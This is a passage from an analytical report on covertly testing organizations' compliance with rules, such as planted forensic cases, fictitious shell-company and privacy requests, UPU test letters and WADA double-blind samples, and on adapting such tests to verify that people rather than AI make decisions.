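With the organization's help, a tester could plant false recommendations instead of submitting difficult claims. The tester would submit five simple, invented claims, have the software recommend the wrong decision on each, and report a violation only if the official followed all five. An official who signs everything would always fail. One who accepted 9% of wrong recommendations, like the public in the decision-support experiment, would fail about six times in a million (0.09⁵), and one who accepted 40% would fail 1% of the time. The test is weaker against an official who carefully checks one file in ten, because that official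 would fail only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The claims have to be invented because a false recommendation on a real one could make someone lose their benefits.

Houston's program shows how much cooperation such tests can require. The police gave the quality division access to their records and evidence systems so that it could create believable case numbers, and they supplied drugs and guns that they were about to destroy. Several officers let the division submit requests in their names, and it tells them each time so that they don't expose the test if an analyst calls with a question. Case managers also stand between requesters and analysts, an arrangement that *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes as necessary for blind testing.

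The running costs are moderate. Hundl and colleagues recommend at least two full-time employees, and in 2018 the division aimed to make enough tests to equal about 5% of each section's caseload. Supplies for the blood tests cost about $29,000 that year, and those for most other sections cost a few hundred dollars or less.

Houston's management wanted the tests to succeed. A treaty would need similar help from organizations that might be breaking the rule, although some international bodies already send blind samples to laboratories that have agreed to receive them. An inspector could write the planted cases and ask a separate unit in the organization to insert them, as Houston's quality division does. But if that unit warned the officials, they would read those files carefully and go back to approving the rest.

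## Requests for anonymous companies that tested an international standard

A group of political scientists has tested whether businesses that set up companies for customers find out who those customers are. They tested firms in most of the world's countries without help from the firms or their governments, whereas the Houston laboratory helped to test itself.

A shell company does no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. If nobody has recorded its real owner, the police can hardly trace the money passing through it. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a cargo plane that Thai forces seized in 2009 with 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that had hired the plane had one director, a cook at a Burger King in Auckland who signed company papers for $15 each. The people behind the company remained unknown.

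The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering, and nearly every country has agreed to follow it. Firms that create and sell companies, here called providers, must identify their customers, and governments must be able to find the real owner of any company. States must impose the standard on providers through their own laws. A treaty that required people rather than AI to make certain decisions would probably work the same way.

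### Twenty-one invented consultants

Findley and colleagues report in their book that they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 providers in 181 countries. Their other publications give slightly different counts. They wrote as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their business confidential. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and, in nearly all versions of the email, which identity documents the provider needed.

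The researchers varied how risky the customer seemed. The low-risk consultants came from eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. The corruption-risk consultants came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk consultants were citizens of one of four countries associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other requests cited the international standard, mentioned legal penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

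For *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) grouped providers by type of country and by whether they were law firms. They then randomly chose an email for each provider within its group, so each kind of email reached a similar mix of providers. They waited at least three months before writing to the same provider again. They also wrote 33 different texts, in case providers forwarded the emails to each other, and used proxy servers to hide that the messages came from the United States.

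The researchers coded a provider as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, partially compliant if an uncertified copy was enough, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification. The other two outcomes were a refusal and no reply. They stopped once a provider had stated its requirements. In an earlier study, Sharman had continued to the final step with 45 providers, and none of them changed its requirements, so the first answers were probably reliable.

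### Tax havens did better than rich countries

In a summary for the magazine IFC Review, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that 48% of the replies did not ask for certified identification, and 22% asked for no identification at all. About a quarter asked for certified documents, and the rest were refusals.

Allred and colleagues compared types of country, using 2,161 requests from low-risk customers. The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries.

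| Providers in | No reply | Certified ID required | No ID required | No ID required, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 33.5% | 36.5% | 4.8% | 7% |
| OECD countries | 46.6% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 25% |
| Developing countries | 55.5% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 18% |

Official attention had suggested nearly the opposite. Most of the countries on the FATF's first blacklist, published in 2000, were tax havens. Havens then came under strong pressure to reform, which may be why their providers had become stricter.

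The FATF also rates each country's compliance, based on questionnaires, visits and discussions among its members. Allred and colleagues checked whether these ratings predicted how providers behaved. The rating for identifying company owners explained less than 4% of the variation between countries, and the ratings for two related rules explained almost none. Some of this mismatch must be noise, because the sample had only about nine providers per country.

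*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger link between written law and providers' compliance than the earlier comparison had. It used a broader index of each country's financial regulations and left out places with fewer than ten replies. The index explained 17% of the variation. The United States was the most important outlier, with providers much laxer than its laws would suggest. A treaty body that relied on states' laws and reports to judge whether people really make the decisions could be misled in the same way.

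Findley, Gullo and colleagues also report a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021. The share of requests that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of providers asking for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. But the repeat used a new, larger list of providers, so the researchers could not tell how much providers' behavior had changed. A verifier who wants to follow compliance over time should keep writing to the same organizations, despite the greater risk of detection.

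### What no reply means

Around 60% of the emails in the first experiment received no answer. The tester can't tell from the lack of a reply whether a provider found the customer too risky, had never dealt with foreigners, or was too busy, or whether a spam filter removed the email before anyone saw it.

Suppose a tester sends similar providers 100 requests from a low-risk customer and 100 from a suspicious one. Ten careful providers ignore the suspicious customer, though they would have asked the low-risk customer for identification. Every other provider would respond the same way to either customer.

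| Outcome | Low-risk customer | Suspicious customer |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60 | 70 |
| Refusal | 10 | 10 |
| Asks for identification | 20 | 10 |
| Offers a company without it | 10 | 10 |
| Violations, share of all requests | 10% | 10% |
| Violations, share of replies | 25% | 33% |

No provider became laxer when it had more reason to be careful, but counting only replies makes it look as if providers did. If every provider that didn't reply would have sold an anonymous company to a customer it chose to answer, the true violation rate would be 70% or 80%.

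The real results show a similar pattern. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* lists the outcomes for each profile, from which we can calculate the following rates for providers outside the United States.

| Profile | Replied | No ID required, of all requests | No ID required, of replies | Certified ID required, of all requests | Certified ID required, of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
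| Low risk | 55% | 8.7% | 15.7% | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Corruption | 46% | 8.9% | 19.1% | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Terrorism | 42% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 36.5% |

Providers asked the terrorism profile for certified identification less often as a share of all requests, but more often as a share of replies. Offers without identification fell from 8.7% to 5.4% of all requests, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. As a share of replies, they fell from 15.7% to 12.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

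To compare profiles, the tester should count all requests, including those that got no reply. Randomization made the providers that received each profile similar, but the profile then influenced which of them replied, so those who replied are no longer comparable. Findley and colleagues suspect that providers inclined to follow the rules did not reply to the corruption profile, while the others did.

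Counting only replies can give a better estimate of how many active providers break the rule. Providers in the United States, which the researchers sampled separately, left 77% of requests unanswered, compared with 49% elsewhere. American providers offered a company without identification in response to 9.2% of all requests, only slightly more often than providers elsewhere, but they did so in 41.5% of their replies, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. If most of the American firms that didn't reply serve only domestic customers, the reply figures are closer to what a foreign criminal would experience.

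The researchers tested that explanation by asking providers that had never answered whether they were still in business and helped international customers. The email did not mention tax or confidentiality. Fewer than 5% replied, according to Allred and colleagues, so most of these providers were probably not avoiding risk. But the check covered only firms that had ignored every earlier email, so it could not detect a firm that answered one customer and ignored another. The random profiles show that this happened. Firms ignored the terrorism profile 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one, and only the profile can explain a gap of that size.

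Tax havens rank above OECD countries for compliance whether unanswered requests count as compliance, as violations or not at all, provided that a lack of reply means the same thing in both groups. The ranking of developing countries is less certain. Their providers offered companies without requiring identification less often than providers in OECD countries did, but they would rank slightly below them if every unanswered request counted as a violation.

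### Requests to 5,000 banks

The same researchers later asked banks to open accounts for shell companies (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*). They set up real companies in places that banks should associate with different risks, including Australia, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. They contacted about 5,000 banks three times each and randomly varied which company wrote, what it said about the rules and how much business it reported.

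This time the researchers sent the harmless question before the experiment, so suspicious emails could not have influenced the answers. About 75% of the banks did not reply. The researchers phoned 95 of these banks and could not reach most of them. In the experiment, 77% of requests received no answer. The two figures are so close that risk probably does not explain most of the unanswered requests.

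Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely. In the 2021 results, the Pakistani entities received fewer replies and more refusals, but most other differences in risk had little effect. Reporting $30 million in business instead of $500,000 made no significant difference. The 116 scholars whom the researchers asked to predict the results had expected banks to react much more strongly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman conclude in *Banking bad?* (2024) that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high- and low-risk customers.

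Their preferred explanation is that banks follow routines. Staff have manuals and checklists so that they don't decide each case in their own way, and many of the replies clearly came from templates. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say they had to be the owner's, so the bank might have checked only the representative who wrote the email.

A tester looking for AI could easily mistake such routines for software. The bank experiment began before chatbots were widely used, yet very different customers received nearly the same answers.

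### Who gave permission

Findley and colleagues had clearance from their university and its ethics board for the first experiment. They don't report getting permission from any of the countries whose firms they deceived. In practice they didn't need it, because the providers advertised to strangers and anyone could write to them.

Allred and colleagues defended the deception on four grounds: it took little of the providers' time, it did them no harm, no other method would have worked, and the benefits were large. They estimate that a provider spent 5 to 10 minutes on a reply, often using standard text. For about 2,800 replies, that is between 230 and 460 hours of work, which seems modest for evidence on a standard that nearly every country has accepted. Their argument that no other method would have worked is also sound, since few firms would admit in a survey that they break the rules.

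The claim that nobody was harmed depends on anonymity: the researchers removed the firms' names from their data, so no provider faced consequences for its answer. A treaty body would usually want to tell the host state which organizations had failed, so it could not use this defense and would have to argue that the organizations deserved the consequences.

The researchers made no false statements to the banks, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They used their own names, one of them owned the companies, and the business figures came from that person's research grants. They did not tell the banks that the requests were part of a study. In 2024, they added that researchers should give weight to the value of holding rich and powerful organizations to account.

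A verifier could borrow this approach by recruiting real people to submit truthful applications that differ only in wording or in which details they emphasize. This would avoid forged documents, but the verifier could no longer invent the cases that would best distinguish people from software. The approach can also be slow. After more than two years, the researchers were still trying to register one of their two Pakistani entities.

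### From identity documents to human decisions

The experiment shows that a small team can test compliance with an international standard almost everywhere by email, without the consent of host states. A government that did the same abroad would face questions about sovereignty that these academics did not face.

Testing for AI decisions would also be harder. A provider that offered a company without asking for identification broke the international standard by making the offer, so one email was enough to show a violation, and the researchers needed statistics only to compare groups. A refusal letter from a benefits office looks the same whether a caseworker or a program made the decision, so the tester has to infer the violation from many letters or from a marker.

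An organization that clearly violates an international standard may still not be at fault. Many countries do not regulate providers, and about 70% of firms surveyed after the experiment did not know about the global standard, according to Allred and colleagues. Likewise, an office that lets AI decide may be obeying its national law, in which case the state has broken the treaty by failing to pass a stricter law.

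The method also works better on organizations that want foreign customers, such as providers and many banks and universities. A benefits office or a court deals mainly with residents, so a foreign tester would need the host state's help with a false identity.

Silence would be even harder to interpret. A provider that ignored the fictitious consultants did not sell them an anonymous company, so the researchers could treat silence as harmless. Under a rule that requires human decisions, silence may be a violation, because software may have discarded the application before anyone saw it. A tester could send harmless questions to check that the office answers its mail at all. If it answers those but never replies to a certain kind of application, a person or software is sorting them, and the tester still has to find out which.

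## Privacy requests that asked organizations about their own practices

A tester can ask an organization about its practices instead of sending it an application. In late 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands emailed such questions to website operators, often under invented names. They stopped after recipients complained.

The questions concerned two laws that let people ask what data a company holds about them, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Teixeira, Mayer and Acar (2021), in *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*, explain that very few websites publish how they handle these requests, so passive observation would have revealed little. The researchers also wanted to know whether websites treat people differently depending on where they are from.

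### Emails from invented users

The researchers took websites from a list of popular sites and from datasets of sites that track people across the web. Their software then looked for each website's address for privacy requests and estimated how likely the address was to be correct. If the likelihood was low, the software sent nothing. If it was fairly high, the software sent an email that described the study. In one such email (Princeton University, 2021), the senders introduced themselves as researchers and asked whether the website implemented either law. If the likelihood was very high, the software sent one or several emails that appeared to come from ordinary users.

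One of these requests went to the operator of a blog called Free Radical. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the sender claimed to live in Nice, France, and asked whether the blog would process a request from someone outside California. The sender asked for a reply "without undue delay and at most within 45 days" and cited a section of the California Civil Code.

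The researchers gave no number of emails or recipients in their public statement, and MediaPost wrote at the time that the number was unclear.

The deadline frightened people. In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner of a hobby website describes thinking that the sender was gathering information for a lawsuit. Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, told MediaPost that recipients could have believed California's attorney general was investigating them. A friend of Kosseff's who runs a nonprofit "was terrified".

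Many of these people had no duty to answer. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (Samarin, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CCPA covered only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. In addition, the 45-day limit applies to consumers' requests for their own data, and the invented users had asked general questions.

The evidence of what the emails cost recipients is anecdotal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021) reports that several recipients consulted outside lawyers, and that many recipients were small organizations with little money. Kosseff, who had practiced privacy law for more than a decade, would have needed to do some research before answering, and wanted Princeton to reimburse some of the legal fees.

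The team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021. Three days later Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologized and took responsibility. The researchers then wrote to recipients to identify the study and recommend that they disregard the earlier email. Teixeira and colleagues confirm in a later version of their statement that the team deleted every reply on 31 December. The study therefore ended without any findings.

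The replies might have been misleading anyway. The hobby website's owner suspected that many recipients had made up a policy only because somebody asked for one. Similarly, an office that has never considered how far its caseworkers may rely on software could write a rule just to answer a question about AI, then describe the rule as its practice.

### Why an ethics board saw no human subjects

Princeton's ethics board ruled that the study was not research on human subjects. The emails asked about websites' policies and did not request information that would identify anyone. Samarin and colleagues, who also studied privacy requests, received the same ruling because they examined institutions' processes and collected no data about individuals.

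The ruling is defensible under that definition, since how a website checks identities is a fact about the website. But the definition leaves out the effect on the person who opens the email. At a large company, that may be a paid privacy officer with a standard answer, but at a hobby website it is the owner, who may worry about it a lot.

Critics thought that boards should consider more than whether a study involves human subjects. According to *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021), many boards consider only that question and so neglect other ethical problems. The paper adds that studies often do involve human subjects when researchers secretly analyze recipients' behavior. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* objects that researchers were using up the scarce time of volunteers who run small websites and write free software.

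Samarin and colleagues spent more than a year working out how to avoid such problems. They selected 160 popular Android apps but wrote only to the 109 developers whose privacy policies mentioned the CCPA, to avoid bothering developers the law did not cover. They asked no legal questions and sent their requests in the way each developer prescribed. The requesters were real Californians who had used the apps under pseudonyms, which the law allows. The researchers argue that a company must respect a legal right whatever the person's reason for using it. That argument is convincing when the person asking has a right to an answer, but the invented users in the Princeton study did not have one.

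Instead of a university board's approval, a treaty body would need a legal basis for any deception, such as the Belgian and EU rules for officials who test under a false identity.

### The burden on recipients and real applicants

A tester can create a lot of work for others with little effort. In *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026) needed only 3 to 5 minutes per company to send privacy requests to data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. A recipient who mistakes a request for a legal threat may spend hours on it.

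Suppose a tester emails 1,000 offices, and each spends ten minutes on a reply. At $40 an hour, the staff time costs about $6,700 in total. If a threatening sentence in the email alarms one office in twenty into hiring a lawyer for three hours at $400 an hour, the legal fees come to $60,000 (50 × 3 × $400), nine times the cost of the staff time. Leaving out that sentence would therefore save recipients more money than halving the number of emails.

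Fictitious applications take longer to process than questions. If a caseworker needs an hour for each of the 400 claims in the food-aid test, the offices lose ten working weeks of staff time, and real applicants wait longer. The harm is greater where places are limited. An invented applicant who gets one of five interviews may take it from a real person, even if the tester withdraws the next day, because the employer may not invite anyone else. A tester can reduce this harm by avoiding competitions for only a few places and by designing applications that reveal early on what the tester needs to know.

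Tests can also make organizations distrust genuine inquiries. Mishcon de Reya warned that organizations that learn they can safely ignore some privacy requests may start to ignore real ones. The Princeton team had to add to this risk to limit the other harm, because its follow-up message told recipients to disregard a privacy inquiry. An office that discovers fictitious claims might likewise demand more documents from everyone, including people who really need food aid.

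### Asking openly whether a machine decided

A real applicant can ask the organization, without any deception, whether a machine made the decision. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to know whether an organization has made an automated decision about them and, if so, to get meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences. Organizations normally have a month to answer and can extend this by two months.

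The right to be told about automated decisions covers only those that are "solely" automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, so an organization has to judge whether its own decisions qualify before it answers. An office where staff routinely approve a system's output may reply in good faith that it makes no automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the details. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

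The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain it, because SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

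The court came close to treating routine approval as automated judgment, but the case involved a score that one company passed to another. The court's reasoning might extend to an office whose caseworkers approve the recommendations of its own software, but the court did not decide that. It also did not say how often a lender must follow the score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### An explanation that contradicted the decision

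In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an organization must tell people about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, she received information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts".

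The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organization "actually applied". Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If the Austrian court established that the score Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer differed from the result of the real assessment, the company also had to explain why.

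The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that an organization must show the data protection authority or a court the information it considers secret, and the authority or court then decides how much the person may see. A treaty could use a similar arrangement, in which an inspector examines how an office makes decisions but doesn't publish the details.

The case also shows how long it can take to get an answer by asking openly. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025. By then an organization could have replaced its software several times. The customer noticed that something was wrong only because the favorable information conflicted with the refusal. If the company had invented an explanation that fit the refusal, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

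### How complete the answers are

Several research teams have sent organizations large numbers of privacy requests. The teams asked about personal data rather than automated decisions, so their results are only a rough guide to how organizations would answer a question about AI.

Samarin and colleagues could check the answers they received because they had first run each app on a phone that recorded everything the app transmitted. They then asked each developer what data it had collected. Of the 109 developers, 80 responded, and 69 of these gave a substantive answer. The recordings showed omissions that no one could have noticed from the answers alone. Of the 69 apps, 55 had collected identifiers, such as a number that singles out a phone, that the developers had not disclosed. For 21 apps, the developers had not disclosed location data.

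Data brokers answered less often. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers’ CCPA Compliance* (2025), van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues used one researcher's real identity to ask 454 brokers for the data they held. More than 40% did not reply.

In a 2026 study, van Kempen and colleagues sent data brokers privacy requests from two fictional Californians. One asked 322 brokers to delete his data, and the other asked 358 to stop selling hers. Only 97 of the 322 reported what they had done about the deletion request. The researchers count the rest as violations, though some brokers may have regarded the confirmation page on their website as an answer.

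The deletion requests also worked as planted cases. They named a man who did not exist, so the correct answer was that the broker had found no data on him. But about eight brokers replied that they had deleted his data, which is 2.5% of the brokers and about 8% of those that reported a result. These brokers did not necessarily lie, since a program or an employee may have sent the same message to everyone. Similarly, an office could send every applicant a letter saying that a caseworker had carefully considered the claim.

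The researchers could not find out whether brokers really delete data, because they used invented people about whom the brokers had no data. They also had to leave out more than 80 brokers that demanded information the researchers could not or would not invent, such as Social Security numbers. One broker sent them a sample of its records that included data about real people, a harm that a tester could hardly foresee.

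### The duty to disclose a chatbot

A newer EU rule requires disclosure even if nobody asks. The European Commission explains that, under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems for interacting with people must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law that postponed other parts of the Act left this date unchanged. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that national authorities can now enforce it.

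The disclosure rule in Article 50 covers conversations more clearly than decisions. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the rule applies only when a person interacts directly with the system, and that simple rule-based replies do not count as AI. A benefits office might therefore have to disclose that a chatbot answers questions on its website, but not that another program ranks the claims. If a caseworker talks to the applicant and a program decides the claim, the office may have nothing to disclose under this rule.

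Compliance would be fairly easy to test, because anyone can open a customer-service chat without a false identity. The tester would note whether a notice appears and then ask whether a person is replying. If the answer is yes, the tester needs a way to check it, such as a marker hidden in a document. The result could still be ambiguous, because an employee who pastes in text from a language model could truthfully claim to be human even though the marker would appear in the reply.

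Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark that text in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the marks survive in the letters organizations send, a tester could look for them without planting anything. But the marks would show only that AI drafted a letter, which an ordinary human-decision rule permits.

### Checking answers with covert tests

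An open question can reveal what a covert test cannot, such as which software an office uses and what its caseworkers see on their screens. It also takes far fewer requests. But the answer may be false, or may come from a legal department that does not know how caseworkers really work.

The two methods work well together when an organization's answer predicts a decision that a tester can check. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €200 a month higher. A tester can send two applications that are otherwise identical to hers, one with her income and one with €200 a month more. The explanation passes the test if the lender approves only the second, but was wrong or incomplete if the lender refuses both.

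A tester can also use planted cases to check an office's statement that its caseworkers read every letter. Suppose a verifier asks 100 offices whether people make their decisions. Twenty leave the decisions to AI, and five of these admit it. The other 95 offices say that people decide, and 15 of them are wrong. Testing all 95 with twenty fictitious claims each would take 1,900 claims. Testing ten of them at random would take only 200 and, with the 94% power calculated for the food-aid test, would have about an 80% chance of catching at least one false answer.

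It would probably miss most of the 15, but every office would know that someone might check its answer. The open question also gives the verifier a written statement to compare with the test results. An office that stayed silent could claim it had misunderstood the rule, but that claim is harder to make after it has described its own practice incorrectly.

The two methods need different permissions. A real applicant in the EU can use the right of access without the host state's permission, but the right belongs to the applicant, not to a foreign inspector. A testing party would need either applicants willing to make requests and share the answers, or a treaty that gives its inspectors a right to ask. An invented applicant probably could not use the right, because the GDPR protects real people.

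## International post and anti-doping laboratories whose members agree to be tested

In two international systems, organizations agree in advance to unannounced tests. Postal operators let outsiders measure their delivery times with disguised letters, and laboratories that test athletes for drugs accept disguised urine and blood samples. Both systems have worked this way for more than ten years.

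### Test letters with radio tags

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) is the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international mail. When a letter crosses a border, the operator that sends it makes a payment, called terminal dues, to the operator that delivers it. In 1999, the UPU's members decided that terminal dues should depend on how well the receiving operator delivers. The UPU's current monitoring system started in 2009 with 530 panelists from 38 countries and a plan to send 24,000 test letters, according to Post & Parcel's *UPU system adopted by 21 Posts*.

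In the technical design published by UPU (2020), a contractor recruits some people to mail letters and others to receive them. The senders put a small radio tag in an ordinary white envelope with a printed address and mail it on a scheduled day. In the destination country, an antenna reads the tag at the building where the receiving operator takes over the mail. The letter then travels with the other mail to its recipient, who records the day it arrived.

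Suppose an operator promises next-day delivery for mail it receives by 4 p.m. If the antenna reads a letter's tag at 3:50 p.m. on Tuesday, the letter should arrive on Wednesday. If the antenna reads it at 4:10 p.m., the operator has until Thursday. The operator's result is the share of test letters that arrive on time, weighted to reflect real mail.

Countries that receive more mail get more test letters, because more money depends on their results. The target is 400 valid letters a year for the smallest recipients and 8,300 for the largest. Using the on-time rates that the UPU assumed for these groups, 78% and 88%, the usual margin of error for a percentage is:

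400 letters: 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 4.1 percentage points

8,300 letters: 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 8,300) = 0.7 percentage points

The UPU requires an accuracy of 5 points and 1 point respectively, which leaves some room for other errors, such as those from testing only certain cities. An operator that wants a more precise result can pay for extra letters, but only for a full calendar year, so it cannot buy them just for the months when it delivers well.

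### What operators agree to and what they are not told

Both states and postal operators give consent. States accept the UPU Convention, which bases terminal dues on the quality of delivery. UPU's *Provisional 2027 quality-linked terminal dues rates* (2026) says that operators must take part in an approved measurement system, although most of those that receive less than 100 tonnes of mail a year can ask for an exemption. Each participating operator also accepts the rules of procedure in UPU's *Quality Link User Group*, a document named after the body in which the measured operators vote. The operator also allows the antennas in its buildings and pays for them.

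An operator therefore knows that test letters will come, roughly how many, and how the UPU will calculate the result, but not who will receive them, because the contractor keeps the recipients' identities secret. Recipients and their close relatives may not work for the post. When test letters come from countries that send the operator little mail, the UPU also conceals which countries these are, so that the operator cannot favor their mail.

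The radio tag is the weak point of the disguise because, although it is invisible from outside, a suitable reader can detect it, and the antennas stand in the operator's own building. UPU therefore withholds the antenna data for 24 hours after a letter passes and does not let operators see readings from individual delivery offices. It also forbids operators to search for the recipients or to set up procedures that speed up only the test letters.

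An operator that happens to discover a test letter must report it. The contractor then replaces the recipient and deletes that person's results from the letter's mailing date onward. This removes results that the discovery may have distorted, but it depends on the operator's honesty. An operator that kept quiet could give that address excellent service until the recipient left the panel.

Operators could also cheat without identifying the test letters. If they left incoming mail outside the antenna's range until just after the daily cutoff, they would gain a day to deliver it. To prevent this, the UPU wants the antennas as close as possible to the point where the operator takes over the mail. It also recommends checking for results that are too good. An operator that promises next-day delivery normally cannot deliver many letters on the day they arrive, so a high share of same-day deliveries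 may mean that the antenna recorded the letters late.

The contractor does most of the practical work. UPU's *Panel management and test-item production* (2021), a call for tenders, lists the contractor's tasks, which include training the panelists, producing the letters, checking the data and answering operators' queries. Recipients may not take part in other market surveys. An outside auditor examines the measurement every year. But the arrangement is not completely neutral, because one of the two measurement systems UPU has approved belongs to the International Post Corporation, which several postal operators own.

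### How results change payments

Operators that take part receive 5% more than the base rate. They then lose a third of 1% for each percentage point by which they miss their target, up to 10%. The target is normally between 75% and 88%, according to the UPU's *QLUG User Manual* (2021). The payments for an operator with a target of 88% are as follows.

| Letters on time | Points below target | Payment, as share of base rate |
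|---|---|---|
| 88% or more | 0 | 105% |
| 82% | 6 | 103% |
| 73% | 15 | 100% |
| 58% or less | 30 or more | 95% |

An operator that does not set up the measurement, and has no exemption, receives 100%. A measured operator that misses its target by more than 15 points receives less than this, so a very slow operator could earn more by staying out. To reduce this temptation, the UPU makes unmeasured operators pay the higher rates that good performers have earned, but gives them no discount from the base rate when others perform badly.

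Because payments change gradually with the measured result, errors do limited harm. If the result for a small country is wrong by 5 points, its operator gains or loses at most 1.7% of the base rate, and nobody has to declare that it broke a rule. In the food-aid test, by contrast, one extra wrong refusal could change an office's result from a pass to a violation. A treaty with small, graduated consequences could accept more uncertainty about each organization than one that publicly accused offenders.

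Operators can challenge individual letters as well as their overall results. For example, they can have a letter removed if the sending country misrouted it. They can also exclude a batch of letters that arrived together if it contained at least three test letters and more than three times the planned daily number from that country. These rules protect the receiving operator from other operators' mistakes.

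If an operator and its measurement provider cannot settle a query, a committee of five experts elected by the measured operators decides. The operator can appeal to the assembly of all measured operators, which needs a two-thirds majority to decide, and then to three arbitrators. It has 30 days to take the case to each stage. The disputed payment rates remain in force meanwhile, so an appeal does not postpone the consequences of a bad result. Many of the judges work for operators that would have to pay more if the appeal succeeded, so they have a stake in the outcome, but also a reason to examine weak excuses closely.

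### Letters to streets that do not exist

Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014), in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, tested another postal duty from outside the system. Every country in their study had agreed to return letters it could not deliver. The UPU's rules required countries to send these letters back within a month of arrival, at the expense of the sender's country.

The researchers mailed ten letters to each of 159 countries between December 2010 and February 2011, two to each of the country's five largest cities. Each address had a real city and postal code but an invented business and street, which they named after a Nobel laureate in economics or a famous composer. They avoided real streets because a mail carrier might have left the letter at a nearby house, and the researchers could not have told whether it had been misdelivered or thrown away. Each envelope was marked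 with a request to return the letter if it was undeliverable, and contained a single page so that nobody would open it to look for valuables.

The researchers then recorded returns until February 2012. Of the letters, 59% came back, but only 35% came back within 90 days, a limit the researchers considered a generous reading of the deadline.

| Countries by income | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days |
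|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 60% |
| Upper middle | 67% | 43% |
| Lower middle | 56% | 30% |
| Low | 32% | 9% |

Income explained only part of the variation between countries. Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, including Canada and Norway but also Uruguay and Algeria. Sixteen returned none, including Russia, Egypt and Cambodia. The postal systems' staff, equipment and technology explained about 30% of the variation. Countries whose governments hired officials on merit also tended to return more letters.

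Ten letters per country are too few to rank individual countries. At 95% confidence, a country that returned all ten could have a true return rate as low as 69%, and one that returned none could have a rate as high as 31%. The differences between income groups are much more reliable, because each group received about 390 letters.

The study also could not show whether a missing letter was lost on the way to the country or on the way back. The UPU's antennas solve this problem for delivery times by allowing timing to start when the receiving operator becomes responsible for the letter. An outsider could not install these antennas without the operator's consent.

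The outside test had the advantage of being simple. Anyone can mail a letter, and postage for all 1,590 cost less than $1,600. Chong and colleagues could use the results to criticize governments, but they did not change any payments, and no operator had agreed in advance that ten letters were a fair test. Chong and colleagues call failing to return a letter a violation of an international agreement, but an operator that disputed this had no procedure for showing that the letter had never arrived.

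### Samples that look like an athlete's

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories that analyze athletes' urine and blood. Barroso (2023), a senior WADA official, explains that a laboratory must perform satisfactorily on test samples to obtain and keep accreditation. A laboratory that seeks accreditation therefore agrees to be tested.

WADA sends laboratories two kinds of test samples. Laboratories know that a "blind" sample is a test, so despite the name, these samples resemble the announced tests that forensic laboratories take. Laboratories receive three rounds of five blind samples a year. A "double-blind" sample looks like a routine sample from an athlete, so it corresponds to the planted cases at the Houston laboratory.

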